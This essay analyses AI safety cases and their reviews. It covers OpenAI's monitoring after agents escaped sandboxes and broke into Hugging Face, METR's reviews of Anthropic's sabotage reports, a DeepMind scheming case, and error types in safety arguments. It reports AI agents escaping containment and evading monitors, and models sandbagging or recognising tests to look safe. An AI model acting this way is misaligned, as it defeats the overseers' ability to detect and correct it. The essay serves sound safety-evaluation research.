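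A developer that finds and repairs many flaws makes its system safer, but also learns that the system had more flaws than it thought. If a campaign finds n flaws and its detection rate is d, about n(1 − d)/d remain. In an invented example where a campaign finds 20 flaws, about nine remain if the detection rate is 70%, and about 37 if it is 35%. A long list of repairs is therefore not by itself a reason to restore the original premise. OpenAI did not fully restore it. It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, although it still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments.

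Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the company's most reassuring finding, that the campaign found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This claim is narrower than the one that failed in September. It does not exclude hidden routes that take some effort, or easy routes that the monitors would notice. For easy routes of that kind, safety depends on the monitors and on how fast somebody stops the run. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitors during a three-week review that ended on 11 August. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

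### Why a replay is weaker than a fresh test

In October OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the July incident by replaying the agents' recorded activity. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

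The result shows that the new monitors would have caught the July incident that led OpenAI to expand them. It is much weaker evidence that they will catch the next one, because the people who built them knew what had happened. Suppose a good monitoring system catches 90% of new kinds of escape and a poor one catches 30%, and an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have either. If the system catches an escape its designers had never seen, the observer's confidence that it is good should rise from 50% to 75%, because a good system is three times as likely to succeed. On a replay of the July incident, a good system might succeed 99% of the time and a poor one 90%, so success would raise the observer's confidence only to 52%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks a poor system would probably pass the replay will reach a similar conclusion.

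Recorded agents also cannot react to the monitors. If the monitors had been running in July, someone might have blocked the agents' first route, and the agents might then have tried a quieter one. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had used a different kind of replay for the long-running model whose failures its pre-release tests had missed. It put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved and let it act again with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A model that acts again can respond to the safeguards, but it may also behave differently by chance, and OpenAI notes that it could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. If the model behaves well the second time, the replay may not have tested whether the safeguards can catch misbehaviour.

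The September escape is better evidence about the monitors than either replay, because the agent used a route that nobody had prepared for. Business Today reports the 15-minute detection alongside the replay result, and both favour the monitors. But an observer should not simply count September as one success out of one, because OpenAI learned of the escape from the monitors and might never have known about it if they had missed it. Correcting for this requires searching the records for escapes by a method that does not depend on the monitors. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Comparing the incidents in that review with those that the monitors flagged at the time would give a better estimate of the detection rate than any replay.

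Developers can get new evidence from staged escapes instead of waiting for real ones. Kumari reports that OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents try to evade or disable them. Such a test is most informative when the people who design the escapes do not build the monitors or tell the builders what to expect. If the monitors caught all of 30 unrelated escapes, OpenAI could rule out a miss rate above about 10%, by the same calculation as for the chatbot that refused every request. That bound would apply only to escapes like those the designers had thought of.

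## What can reviewers of the written argument find?

In argument review, people examine a written safety case and try to refute it. Reviewers can question principles and figures that a red team takes for granted. They can do some of this from the published argument alone, but for the rest they need records or answers from staff that only the developer can provide.

### The steps of a review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy. The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. It asks whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer began by reading DeepMind's paper alone and writing down doubts, so that nobody's first impression influenced the others. They set out to show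 that the system was not safe to deploy, because the authors of a safety case tend to look for evidence that it is. The main work then had six parts:

1. **Fix the claim and its scope.** The reviewers ask which decision the safety case supports, which harms and users it covers, and how long it remains valid. DeepMind's covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
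2. **Model the system.** They describe what the developer claims is safe, which might be a bare language model or one with memory, tools, safeguards and human overseers. DeepMind had not published such a description, so the reviewers wrote their own.
3. **List paths to harm.** They do this themselves and compare the result with the developer's list. In some paths a model causes harm directly, and in others it weakens defences that a later model exploits. The severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it determine how strong the argument needs to be.
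4. **Check each inference.** Two reviewers took one branch of DeepMind's argument each, noted a defeater wherever a step might fail, and then criticised each other's work. The team also looked for counter-examples to the general principles and read the literature cited for them.
5. **Weigh the evidence.** They judge how strongly each test result supports the claim.
6. **Write counter-cases.** A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision. The team wrote three, against DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on testing the product without examining the organisation that made it.

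Each reviewer spent about a day a week on this for three months. Together they spent roughly four person-months on a single round of criticism.

Some steps were more useful than others. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them see it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend the exercise only if time permits. The team did not try to assess its confidence in the top-level claim because too many defeaters were still unanswered. The first solitary reading was very productive: together, the reviewers noticed many of the problems that they later worked out in detail, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more.

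A developer that wants a quick answer could therefore get much of the benefit in much less than four person-months. The reviewers say they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents if they had been in close contact with DeepMind. But a longer review does not find everything either. When the reviewers returned to their first notes at the end, they found significant points they had never developed. One was that DeepMind treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. Another was that an argument relying on human oversight looks more like a control argument than an inability argument.

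Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' good opinion of the method is not quite independent. There was also no comparison team that read the same paper without using the method.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on much more access to the developer. It examines Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams and samples of its test data.

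METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. One was that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought. Another was that Anthropic had shared with METR every way it knew to make the model more capable.

The checklist exposed an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers and compare their answers with the company's. It had done only one such interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

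METR's main objection was to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and so would probably have given away any deceptive motive. METR replied that hiding a motive may not be a complex task, because a model could learn in training not to mention its misaligned goals without working out a plan to conceal them. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model's abilities were limited. Over about ten weeks, the number of issues in METR's review fell from 23, six of them significant, to 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by changing the report or explaining itself.

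METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and makes two major objections. The first is that Anthropic's alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests, and that Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model did so or how this changed its behaviour. The second is that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

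Anthropic discussed eight paths to sabotage, and METR found that its arguments about three of them depended on the weak alignment tests. Treating these arguments as three separate reassurances counts the same evidence three times. METR also noticed a missing premise in Anthropic's argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other large AI developers. This is much easier to believe if none of them uses Claude on a large scale. The 2025 report stated this condition, but the new one did not.

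Some faults became known only because Anthropic disclosed them privately. An automated scan for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the environments, though staff had done a basic check of those. An experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. The weaker performance made the model slightly less worrying, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments. METR was right to respond this way, because a mistake that makes a system look too dangerous is still evidence about how carefully the work was done.

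METR sent its draft to Anthropic two weeks after starting, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues.

### A conclusion without enough support

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, is more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think Anthropic's evidence established it.

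The evidence was mainly the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. It also thought that the survey's title and wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

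Five of the 16 participants had at first given higher answers. Three thought the model could probably reach this level, and two thought it already had. Anthropic went back only to these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed people to change their minds, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

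METR also disputed the inference from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress might become dangerously fast without full automation, if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

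Later in the year METR studied this kind of acceleration directly. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. These findings show that a safety argument about automated research has to address partial automation, though they do not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

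### What access each kind of error needs

The sorting in this table is an interpretation, not the reviewers' own.

| Kind of error | Example from the reviews | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Anthropic's principle that a model which cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind | The written argument, knowledge of the field and published work |
| Modelling | Anthropic's first account of how training had affected the chain of thought | Detailed questions to the developer, and ideally staff or records to confirm the answers |
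| Calculation | Anthropic's report that all 16 employees thought the model fell short | The individual answers, including what happened after the survey |

Reviewers can find theory errors with very little access. The DeepMind team questioned the central premise of that safety case after almost no contact with the company. Modelling errors are harder to find, because a description of a system can be clear and consistent but false, and an outsider cannot tell from the description alone. To find calculation errors, reviewers need the raw results or a developer willing to point out its own mistakes.

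Access also helps reviewers drop bad objections. METR withdrew several after Anthropic gave private explanations, such as why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. The DeepMind reviewers had no such opportunity, so some of their doubts may have good answers in documents they never saw.

Even METR often had to take the developer's word. In 2025 it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into its newer models. This kind of review is good at finding honest mistakes, such as the error about training pressure. It would be much less effective against a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers, because the developer chooses the documents, answers the questions and employs the people who might contradict it.

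### How a review can fail

METR says that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about automated research. It came to agree because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field. METR (2026) says in its summary that it would also have been less confident in its March verdict on sabotage if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

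METR is right to use all the evidence it has, and it is open about doing so. But evidence gathered after a release cannot justify the decision to release, so the next model will need an argument that works before anyone has used the model.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the chatbot that refused every request, it gives only an upper bound on the rate of catastrophes. Ten weeks without a catastrophe rule out only rates higher than about one every three weeks. METR had better evidence because it also considered smaller incidents and signs of new abilities, which would probably appear before a catastrophe.

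People responsible for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, made a much worse mistake of this kind. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

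BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice on the work, approved the safety case without checking it properly. Neither the safety case nor QinetiQ's approval led anyone to deal with the fire hazard. A reviewer who sees an open hazard listed in an aircraft's safety case, or an unanswered defeater listed in an AI developer's, may assume that somebody is dealing with it.

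### How reliably do reviewers spot flaws?

Researchers have studied the kinds of mistake in safety arguments more than how often reviewers catch them. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, based partly on fallacies they had found in real safety cases. Reviewers can use it as a list of mistakes to look for, such as circular reasoning or a conclusion drawn from too few examples, but it does not measure how often reviewers find them. In the DeepMind review, more experienced readers noticed more problems at first sight, but this is weak evidence because the review involved only six people and one safety case.

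Language models might help by proposing defeaters. Usman Gohar and colleagues tried this in *CoDefeater* (2024) on safety arguments for two systems, and the models proposed some defeaters that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones. Relying on a model to establish facts is riskier than asking it for defeaters, because a person can discard a bad suggestion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

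Researchers test auditors of AI models by planting faults for them to find. Developers could test reviewers the same way, by inserting known errors into copies of a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted theory errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60%. That estimate would be better than a guess, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

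Take the invented cyberattack case again. A red team that finds 70% of modelling errors had found nothing, which left the reader's estimate of the risk at about 1 in 980. If these reviewers now find nothing wrong with the theory, the chance that the argument is sound rises to

0.846 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.095 × 0.7) ≈ 0.937,

and her estimate of the risk falls to about 1 in 1,380. Over the whole range of possible detection rates, the result lies between about 1 in 1,180 and 1 in 1,620. The improvement is worth having, because argument review reduces a doubt that the red team could not touch. But her estimate is still about seven times the developer's figure.

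### Safety cases or risk reports?

People who agree that developers should publish their reasoning disagree about what form it should take. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In aerospace, engineers work on the safety case from the start of design until the aircraft is retired. They can call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because nothing went wrong in testing. Feakins and colleagues say AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made at the end of development, that the developer has looked for problems and found none. They also object to the notation in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two.

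They conclude from this that if developers do not adopt the methods of other industries, AI researchers can no longer justify safety cases by pointing to their use in those industries. The logic is good, but the justification was never very strong, because there is little evidence from those industries either.

Defenders of the AI work can reply that Clymer and colleagues deliberately covered only deployment decisions and said that others could adapt their framework to training. Buhl and colleagues discuss the earlier stages, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's September guidelines go further by requiring documentation before a training run continues. But they still apply only after the company has chosen what kind of model to build, and an aerospace engineer would want the safety case to start when that choice is made.

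Feakins and colleagues report a different complaint from Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies only to poor imitations. This reply is too easy, because the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method and still became what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors already believed.

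The main alternative in use is Anthropic's risk reports, which are written in ordinary prose without the formal structure of a safety case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits he was wrong to be sceptical of them. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, and he found almost all of it new, including alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Promising to describe the risk gives a developer a reason to include such facts, which it would have a reason to omit if it had to prove its model safe.

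METR has had trouble reviewing arguments in this form. When it reviewed the report on automated research, it had to pick out the main claims itself because Anthropic had not marked them. In 2025 it complained that it could not tell which evidence would have changed Anthropic's conclusion if it had come out differently. A diagram of claims and evidence would have addressed both problems. DeepMind's safety case had such a diagram but gave too little support for some of the boxes. A developer could fairly easily combine the two forms by adding a one-page diagram to a long risk report.

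Some critics object to the vocabulary in any form of safety argument. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organisations had replaced established safety terms with ill-defined ones. They think this lets companies decide how much risk other people should accept, and makes claims that nobody can verify sound like engineering. A developer can answer that a written claim gives critics something definite to attack, as both sets of reviews show, but that is true only to the extent that its terms are well defined. DeepMind's reviewers had to decide for themselves what "severe harm" meant, and "very low but not negligible" could describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

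### OpenAI's four assessors

The four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 will examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment. The table combines this account with those in Mother Jones and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

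| Assessor | Remit | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR | One assessment of dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and one of whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises such behaviour | Narrower than METR had proposed in October; the scope of the monitoring assessment was still under discussion |
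| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient and, in 2027, how it uses the results to decide on releases | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These remits cover models, tests and monitors more than the written argument. Apollo's is the closest to a safety case. As thezvi reports, six people will spend four months on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Checking these could expose serious modelling errors. But all four could be true of a model that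 is still dangerous because it has learned to subvert its safeguards without any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR raised this objection to Anthropic's argument in 2025, and Apollo will need to consider it too.

Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will then know that information is missing, though not what it is.

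Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say on so much of it. thezvi thinks the four organisations are good choices, but that the agreements fall short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic had kept a general right to veto publication, which METR wanted replaced with a right only to redact.

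Redaction can still leave outsiders unable to check the work. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's November study of acceleration, a separate project that began before the new arrangement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster.

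## Where does the threefold division break down?

Ord and colleagues took most of their examples from physics and engineering, where researchers agree on the main theories and the objects they study, such as asteroids, don't behave differently when observed. AI developers have neither advantage, and some of the faults in their safety cases fit the threefold division badly or not at all.

### The border moves

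Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. Ord and colleagues count this as a theory error because physics itself was incomplete. They add that ignoring radioactivity today would be a modelling error, since the theory is now available and only has to be applied. The same omission can therefore be either kind of error, depending on what is known at the time.

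Even by the physics of Kelvin's own day, the classification of his error is open to dispute. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that the Earth could be billions of years old if its interior carried heat better than Kelvin assumed. Perry's argument needed no new physics, so Kelvin may have made a modelling error from the start.

Calculation errors are also hard to separate from the other two kinds. Ord and colleagues give the number of human chromosomes as an example of a minor theory that lasted surprisingly long. For more than 30 years, biologists believed there were 48, when there are 46. But they had miscounted, and if a careful recount of the same slides would have given 46, this looks like a calculation error. Similarly, Ord and colleagues discuss under calculation how programmers of computer simulations often replace equations for smooth change with small steps on a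 grid. But choosing the grid is also part of modelling, because it is a choice about how to represent the world.

The border between theory and model is even harder to draw in AI safety, because the field has few settled theories. Ord and colleagues associate theories with broad application and with more confidence than models deserve. A physicist who doubts a collision estimate will therefore check the model before she questions general relativity. In an AI safety case, the theory is often the less certain part. Google DeepMind can retest whether Gemini notices a limit on its output, but nobody has a well-tested theory of how much stealth an AI needs to do severe harm. A reader who checked the model first would start with the stronger part of that safety case.

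Knowledge about AI safety also grows quickly, so these labels soon go out of date. If a developer had measured a model's abilities with plain prompts before anyone knew how much tools and scaffolding could add, it would have relied on a false general principle, which is a theory error. A developer that did the same in 2026 would be ignoring a well-known fact about its users, which is a modelling error.

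The best reply is to attach a date to the label. Given what people knew in 1880, Kelvin's mistake was a theory error, and no reviewer of the time could have found it by reading his papers more carefully. A competent reviewer should find it now, because current knowledge makes it a modelling error. Dated labels are therefore useful to someone deciding whom to hire. They don't rescue another use of the division, which Ord and colleagues suggest: using the historical record to put bounds on the chance that a theory or a model is inadequate. If past errors change category as knowledge grows, counting them is little help in estimating how often the next safety case will contain each kind.

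### One team can get everything wrong

Ord and colleagues assume that calculations go wrong independently of the theory and the model. In practice, the same people usually choose the theory, build the model and do the calculations, working to the same deadline and hoping for the same answer. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular result tend to reach it, though they discuss this as a danger for modelling. People can also let the result they want influence which calculations they double-check.

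An invented example shows when the assumption matters. Half of all teams are careful and have a 99% chance of getting each of the three parts right. The other half are rushed and have an 80% chance for each. A reader who cannot tell which kind she is dealing with should put the chance that the whole argument is sound at

½ × 0.99³ + ½ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.74.

If she treats the calculations as independent of the rest, she gets 0.72, so the assumption does little damage at this stage.

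Then a reviewer finds a calculation error, and the developer corrects it. Rushed teams make calculation errors 20 times as often as careful ones, so the reader should now be 95% sure that this team was rushed. The chance that its theory and model are both adequate falls to 66%, whereas it would have stayed at 81% if the three kinds of error were independent. A corrected mistake is therefore a reason to look harder at everything else, as METR did when it learned of faults in Anthropic's experiments.

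AI tools can also link the three kinds of error. Barrett and colleagues examined this in their trial of a safety case for RobotCorp, the fictional company that reused DeepMind's premise. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, and it wants an AI agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. It plans to check the agent's code with several automated tools that detect faults in different ways. Barrett and colleagues object that RobotCorp chose the tools to be different but only assumes that they are. If the tools all miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one would. If the agent helped to write them, they may well miss the same faults as the agent.

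The agent also writes tests, comments and descriptions of its own changes, and people may use these as evidence that the code is safe. An agent with a wider role could introduce all three kinds of error by writing the marking program, the description of the system and the summary of research behind the main premise. RobotCorp plans to give no weight to anything the agent has written until someone establishes it independently, and to keep the agent away from the safety case. Barrett and colleagues note that this exclusion is a policy that no mechanism yet enforces.

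### How much a second argument adds

Ord and colleagues' main remedy for doubt about one argument is to add a second, independent one. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. But if half of each argument's chance of being unsound comes from a source they share, such as an incomplete threat model, the chance that both are unsound rises to about 1 in 200.

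Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked this out in detail for a software safety system, such as one that shuts down a reactor. The claim is that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed. Engineers support the claim in two ways:

- In the testing argument, the software handles 4,602 trial demands without a failure. This relies on an oracle, the means by which the testers decide whether each response was correct.
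- In the verification argument, the engineers prove that the software meets its written specification. This relies on the specification being right.

If the engineers have misunderstood what the system should do, they may get both the specification and the oracle wrong. The software would then pass both checks and still be dangerous.

To show how much this matters, Littlewood and Wright suppose a 20% chance that the specification is wrong and a verification process that never errs when the specification is right. If a wrong specification never comes with a wrong oracle, the doubt remaining after both successes is 0.022%. If it always does, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

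In a less extreme example, each argument alone leaves about 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Littlewood and Wright use this to show that a second argument can cut doubt to about a third. They describe wrong specifications and wrong oracles as positively associated, but the probabilities they print show a negative association. The oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, and only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. Their formula gives quite different results if the association changes, even if the overall chance of each fault stays the same.

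| If the specification is wrong, a wrong oracle is | Doubt left by both arguments |
|---|---|
| Less likely (the probabilities as printed) | 4.5% |
| Equally likely | 6.9% |
| More likely, by the same amount | 9.1% |

If the association is positive, as the text says, the second argument removes only about a quarter of the doubt. In another of the paper's examples, where the association really is positive, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%.

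Multiplying the two 12% figures would have given 1.4%, which is far too low even when the two assumptions are unrelated. The imaginary expert in this example had only about 20% doubt about the software before seeing any results. Each 12% figure includes that initial confidence, so multiplying them counts it twice.

An additional favourable result can even lower confidence in a claim. In one example, successful testing alone raises confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%, less than testing alone. This happens because Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that software always passes verification against a wrong specification. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification more likely, which in turn makes bad software more likely. They doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs this example needs, but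 it is a reason not to assume that every favourable result adds confidence.

Developers should therefore choose a second argument that could fail in a different way from the first. More behavioural tests based on the same list of threats may add little. RobotCorp's plan includes a better candidate, which is to put hard physical limits on its robots that apply whatever the software does. Even if the agent's code deceived a reviewer, the robot could not exceed those limits. This argument has weaknesses too, but a misleading test of the agent would not undermine it.

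### Faults with no place in the division

A safety case can fail before anyone chooses a theory if its claim has no definite meaning, because no model can be adequate for a purpose that nobody has settled. RobotCorp did better than most by defining "severe harm", which DeepMind had left undefined, as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. But its top-level claim covers harm caused "over the next 3 months", while the definition measures harm over the lifetime of the products. If a robot built with the agent's code injures two people five years later, the injuries meet the definition but fall outside the claim, read literally.

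An inference can also be invalid even when its premises are true and the arithmetic is correct. RobotCorp allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming. It then divides scheming into two routes, sabotage of the robots' software and direct action on the company's own systems, and allows up to 1 in 40,000 for sabotage alone. The other route has no figure and need only be "controlled to an acceptable residual risk". Both sub-claims could therefore be true while the total risk exceeded the limit. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet set the allocations, so this is unfinished work and not an oversight, but it would be a serious fault in a finished case. The simplest way to repair the division is to let "calculation" cover every step of inference, since a second person can find both arithmetical and logical mistakes by retracing the steps.

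Ord and colleagues deliberately leave out fraud. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, likewise excludes "human wickedness", although he thinks the analyses behind claims that accidents are very unlikely are often wrong. But fraud is not rare enough to ignore. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional errors rather than misconduct, which leaves a large minority. Their basic formula still works for a dishonest argument, because the argument is unsound whatever the reason. However, the probability of catastrophe given an unsound argument should be higher when the cause is fraud, since people seldom falsify a result that was already reassuring. An outsider also cannot rely on the developer's records to check the calculations, because the records may be false too.

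Some arguments become unsound without anyone making a mistake, because the system they describe changes. An AI developer may replace its model next month, whereas the laws of physics behind a collider report stay the same. RobotCorp therefore attaches its claim about code checking to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. After any change, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. Without such a rule, if each update has a 2% chance of making the safety case's description of the system false, the chance after six updates is 11%. The three probabilities therefore need a date and a version, which Ord and colleagues' notation does not include.

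Harm can also come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that many accidents in complex systems happen this way. For example, one software change might record customers' passwords in a temporary file, and another might send temporary files to an outside service. A reviewer could reasonably approve either change on its own. RobotCorp plans to look for such combinations by analysing the agent's whole history of changes, and to test the analysis with attacks spread over two to five changes. Barrett and colleagues point out that no established practice exists for this check, so nobody knows how well it should perform.

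People are among the interacting parts. When Barrett and colleagues compared the RobotCorp case with British government guidance on human insiders, they found that the case omitted the possibility of the AI influencing employees or helping a malicious one. They also list the doubt that using the agent may unpredictably change how employees behave, and consider this doubt serious and impossible to resolve with more evidence.

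These can all still be classed as modelling errors, because a better description of the whole system would include the interactions, but this makes the category very large. A developer that checks its model one component at a time could find every component adequately described and still miss the fault, so it needs a separate check of what the components do together.

### A system that can react to the test

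Unlike a strangelet or a hydrogen bomb, a dangerous AI system might try to make its safety report reassuring. It might deliberately do badly on a test of ability (sandbagging), or recognise a test of behaviour and behave better than it would in use.

A system's ability to recognise a test can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that a system is dangerous, and a test exposes 90% of dangerous systems. If the system passes, her suspicion should fall to about 4%. But if 80% of dangerous systems can recognise the test and will pass it on purpose, and the test exposes 90% of the rest, her suspicion should fall only to 26%. Passing ten more tests of a similar kind would leave it above 25%, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise the others. The calculation that turned 300 clean trials into an upper bound of 1% has the same weakness.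 It is still correct about behaviour in the trials, but the reader wants to know how the system will behave outside them.

When a safety argument fails because the system can recognise tests, the fault can be a modelling error or a theory error. It is a modelling error if the developer's only mistake was to describe the system as unable to recognise tests. The developer can then build more realistic tests and continue. It is a theory error if the developer's general principle is that behaviour in tests shows what a system will do in use. In that case, the developer needs evidence that does not come from the system's own behaviour.

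Events in 2026 provided examples of the problem but did not establish how large it is. Claude Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and Claude Mythos 5 insisted that real companies' systems were part of a simulation. Developers therefore have to worry that a model will behave well, or badly, because it thinks it is in a test.

The best reply comes from control arguments. In listing doubts about the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues rate a model's ability to recognise tests as a high-severity problem for the inability argument but inapplicable to the control arguments. When people plant harmful changes to see whether reviewers catch them, the agent takes no part in the test, so it cannot distort the result.

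"Inapplicable" is still too strong as a general rule. OpenAI uses its own models to attack the barriers around its training runs. If a model held back during these attacks, the barriers would look stronger than they are, and the developer would then rely on them in a control argument. Developers can reduce this risk by also using human attackers, or models they have other reasons to trust.

### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

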